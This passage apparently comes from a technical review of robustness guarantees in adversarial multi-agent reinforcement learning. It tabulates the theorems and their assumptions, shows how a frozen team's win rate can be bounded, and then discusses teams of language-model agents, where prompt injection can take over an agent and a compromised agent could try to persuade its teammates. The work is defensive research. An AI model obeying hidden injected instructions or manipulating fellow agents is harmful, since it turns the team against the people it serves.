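| Existence of a worst attack (Li and colleagues) | Some attack on a fixed policy is the most harmful | The policy stays fixed during the attack | Frozen weights satisfy this, but training may not find the attack |
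| Existence of an equilibrium (Li and colleagues) | There are team policies and attacks that are best responses to each other | Finite states, observations and actions; randomised policies | Training may end somewhere else |
| Convergence of values (Li and colleagues) | Repeated updates reach the optimal Q | Finite tables and exact Bayesian beliefs | Networks approximate both |
| Convergence of policies (Li and colleagues) | Training reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 | Shrinking learning rates, endless visits to every state, a globally stable equilibrium | Learning rates are fixed, training is finite and stability is unproven |
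| Convergence of attackers within a severity band (Kazari and Dán) | The attacker reaches a point that small permitted changes would barely improve | A start inside the band, unbiased estimates, adaptive step sizes | The practical version uses clipped updates and a fixed learning rate |
| Dominance (Li and colleagues) | Acting on beliefs eventually earns at least as much as acting on the prior | Beliefs converge to the true type, and the team plays the best joint policy | A learned belief may be wrong, and an attacker may hide its type |
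| Regret within a severity band (Kazari and Dán) | Regret in band k of K is at most k/K of the reward range | A full view of the state, a known victim and band, an exact maximin policy | Agents have a partial view, infer the type and learn an approximate policy |
| Security regret (Sun and Wang) | The bound in the previous section | Finite, visible states, a central controller and the oracle | There are too many states, and no efficient oracle is known |

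The existence theorems carry over best to the experiments because they assume the least about the controller, but they also show the least about the policy that training produces. The convergence theorems would be more useful, but they depend most heavily on conditions that the experiments don't meet. Liu and colleagues' regret bound for choosing among a finite set of policies is an exception because it uses only the rewards the policies earn. The policies can therefore be neural networks, but the bound compares the defender only with the policies in the set.

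Hoeffding's inequality also holds for any network. Suppose a frozen team wins 70 per cent of 250 new battles against the strongest attacker the tester could train. The tester can then state with 95 per cent confidence that the team's true win rate against that attacker is at least 62 per cent and, with the same confidence, that its worst-case win rate is at most 78 per cent. The battles do not establish any lower bound above zero on the worst-case win rate. Both stated bounds apply only to the simulator used.

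### Teams of language-model agents

Li and colleagues tested their Bayesian methods only on games, as did Kazari and Dán. Sun and Wang cite teams of language-model agents as a motivation, because an outsider can take over such an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads (prompt injection). Their results are theoretical, and they do not apply the method to such a team. *AdvEvo-MARL* does train language-model agents against attackers that keep learning, but its defenders do not rely on a prior or an explicit belief over attacker types.

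The size of the action set is one obstacle. When an agent's action is a message, even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ actions, and Sun and Wang's bound grows with the square root of that number. Another obstacle is defining the list of types. A compromised robot can do only what its motors allow, but a compromised language-model agent can also try to persuade its teammates, so a designer would have to decide which kinds of persuasion count as different types. The test procedure carries over more easily because a tester can freeze the agents and train new attackers against them without solving either problem.
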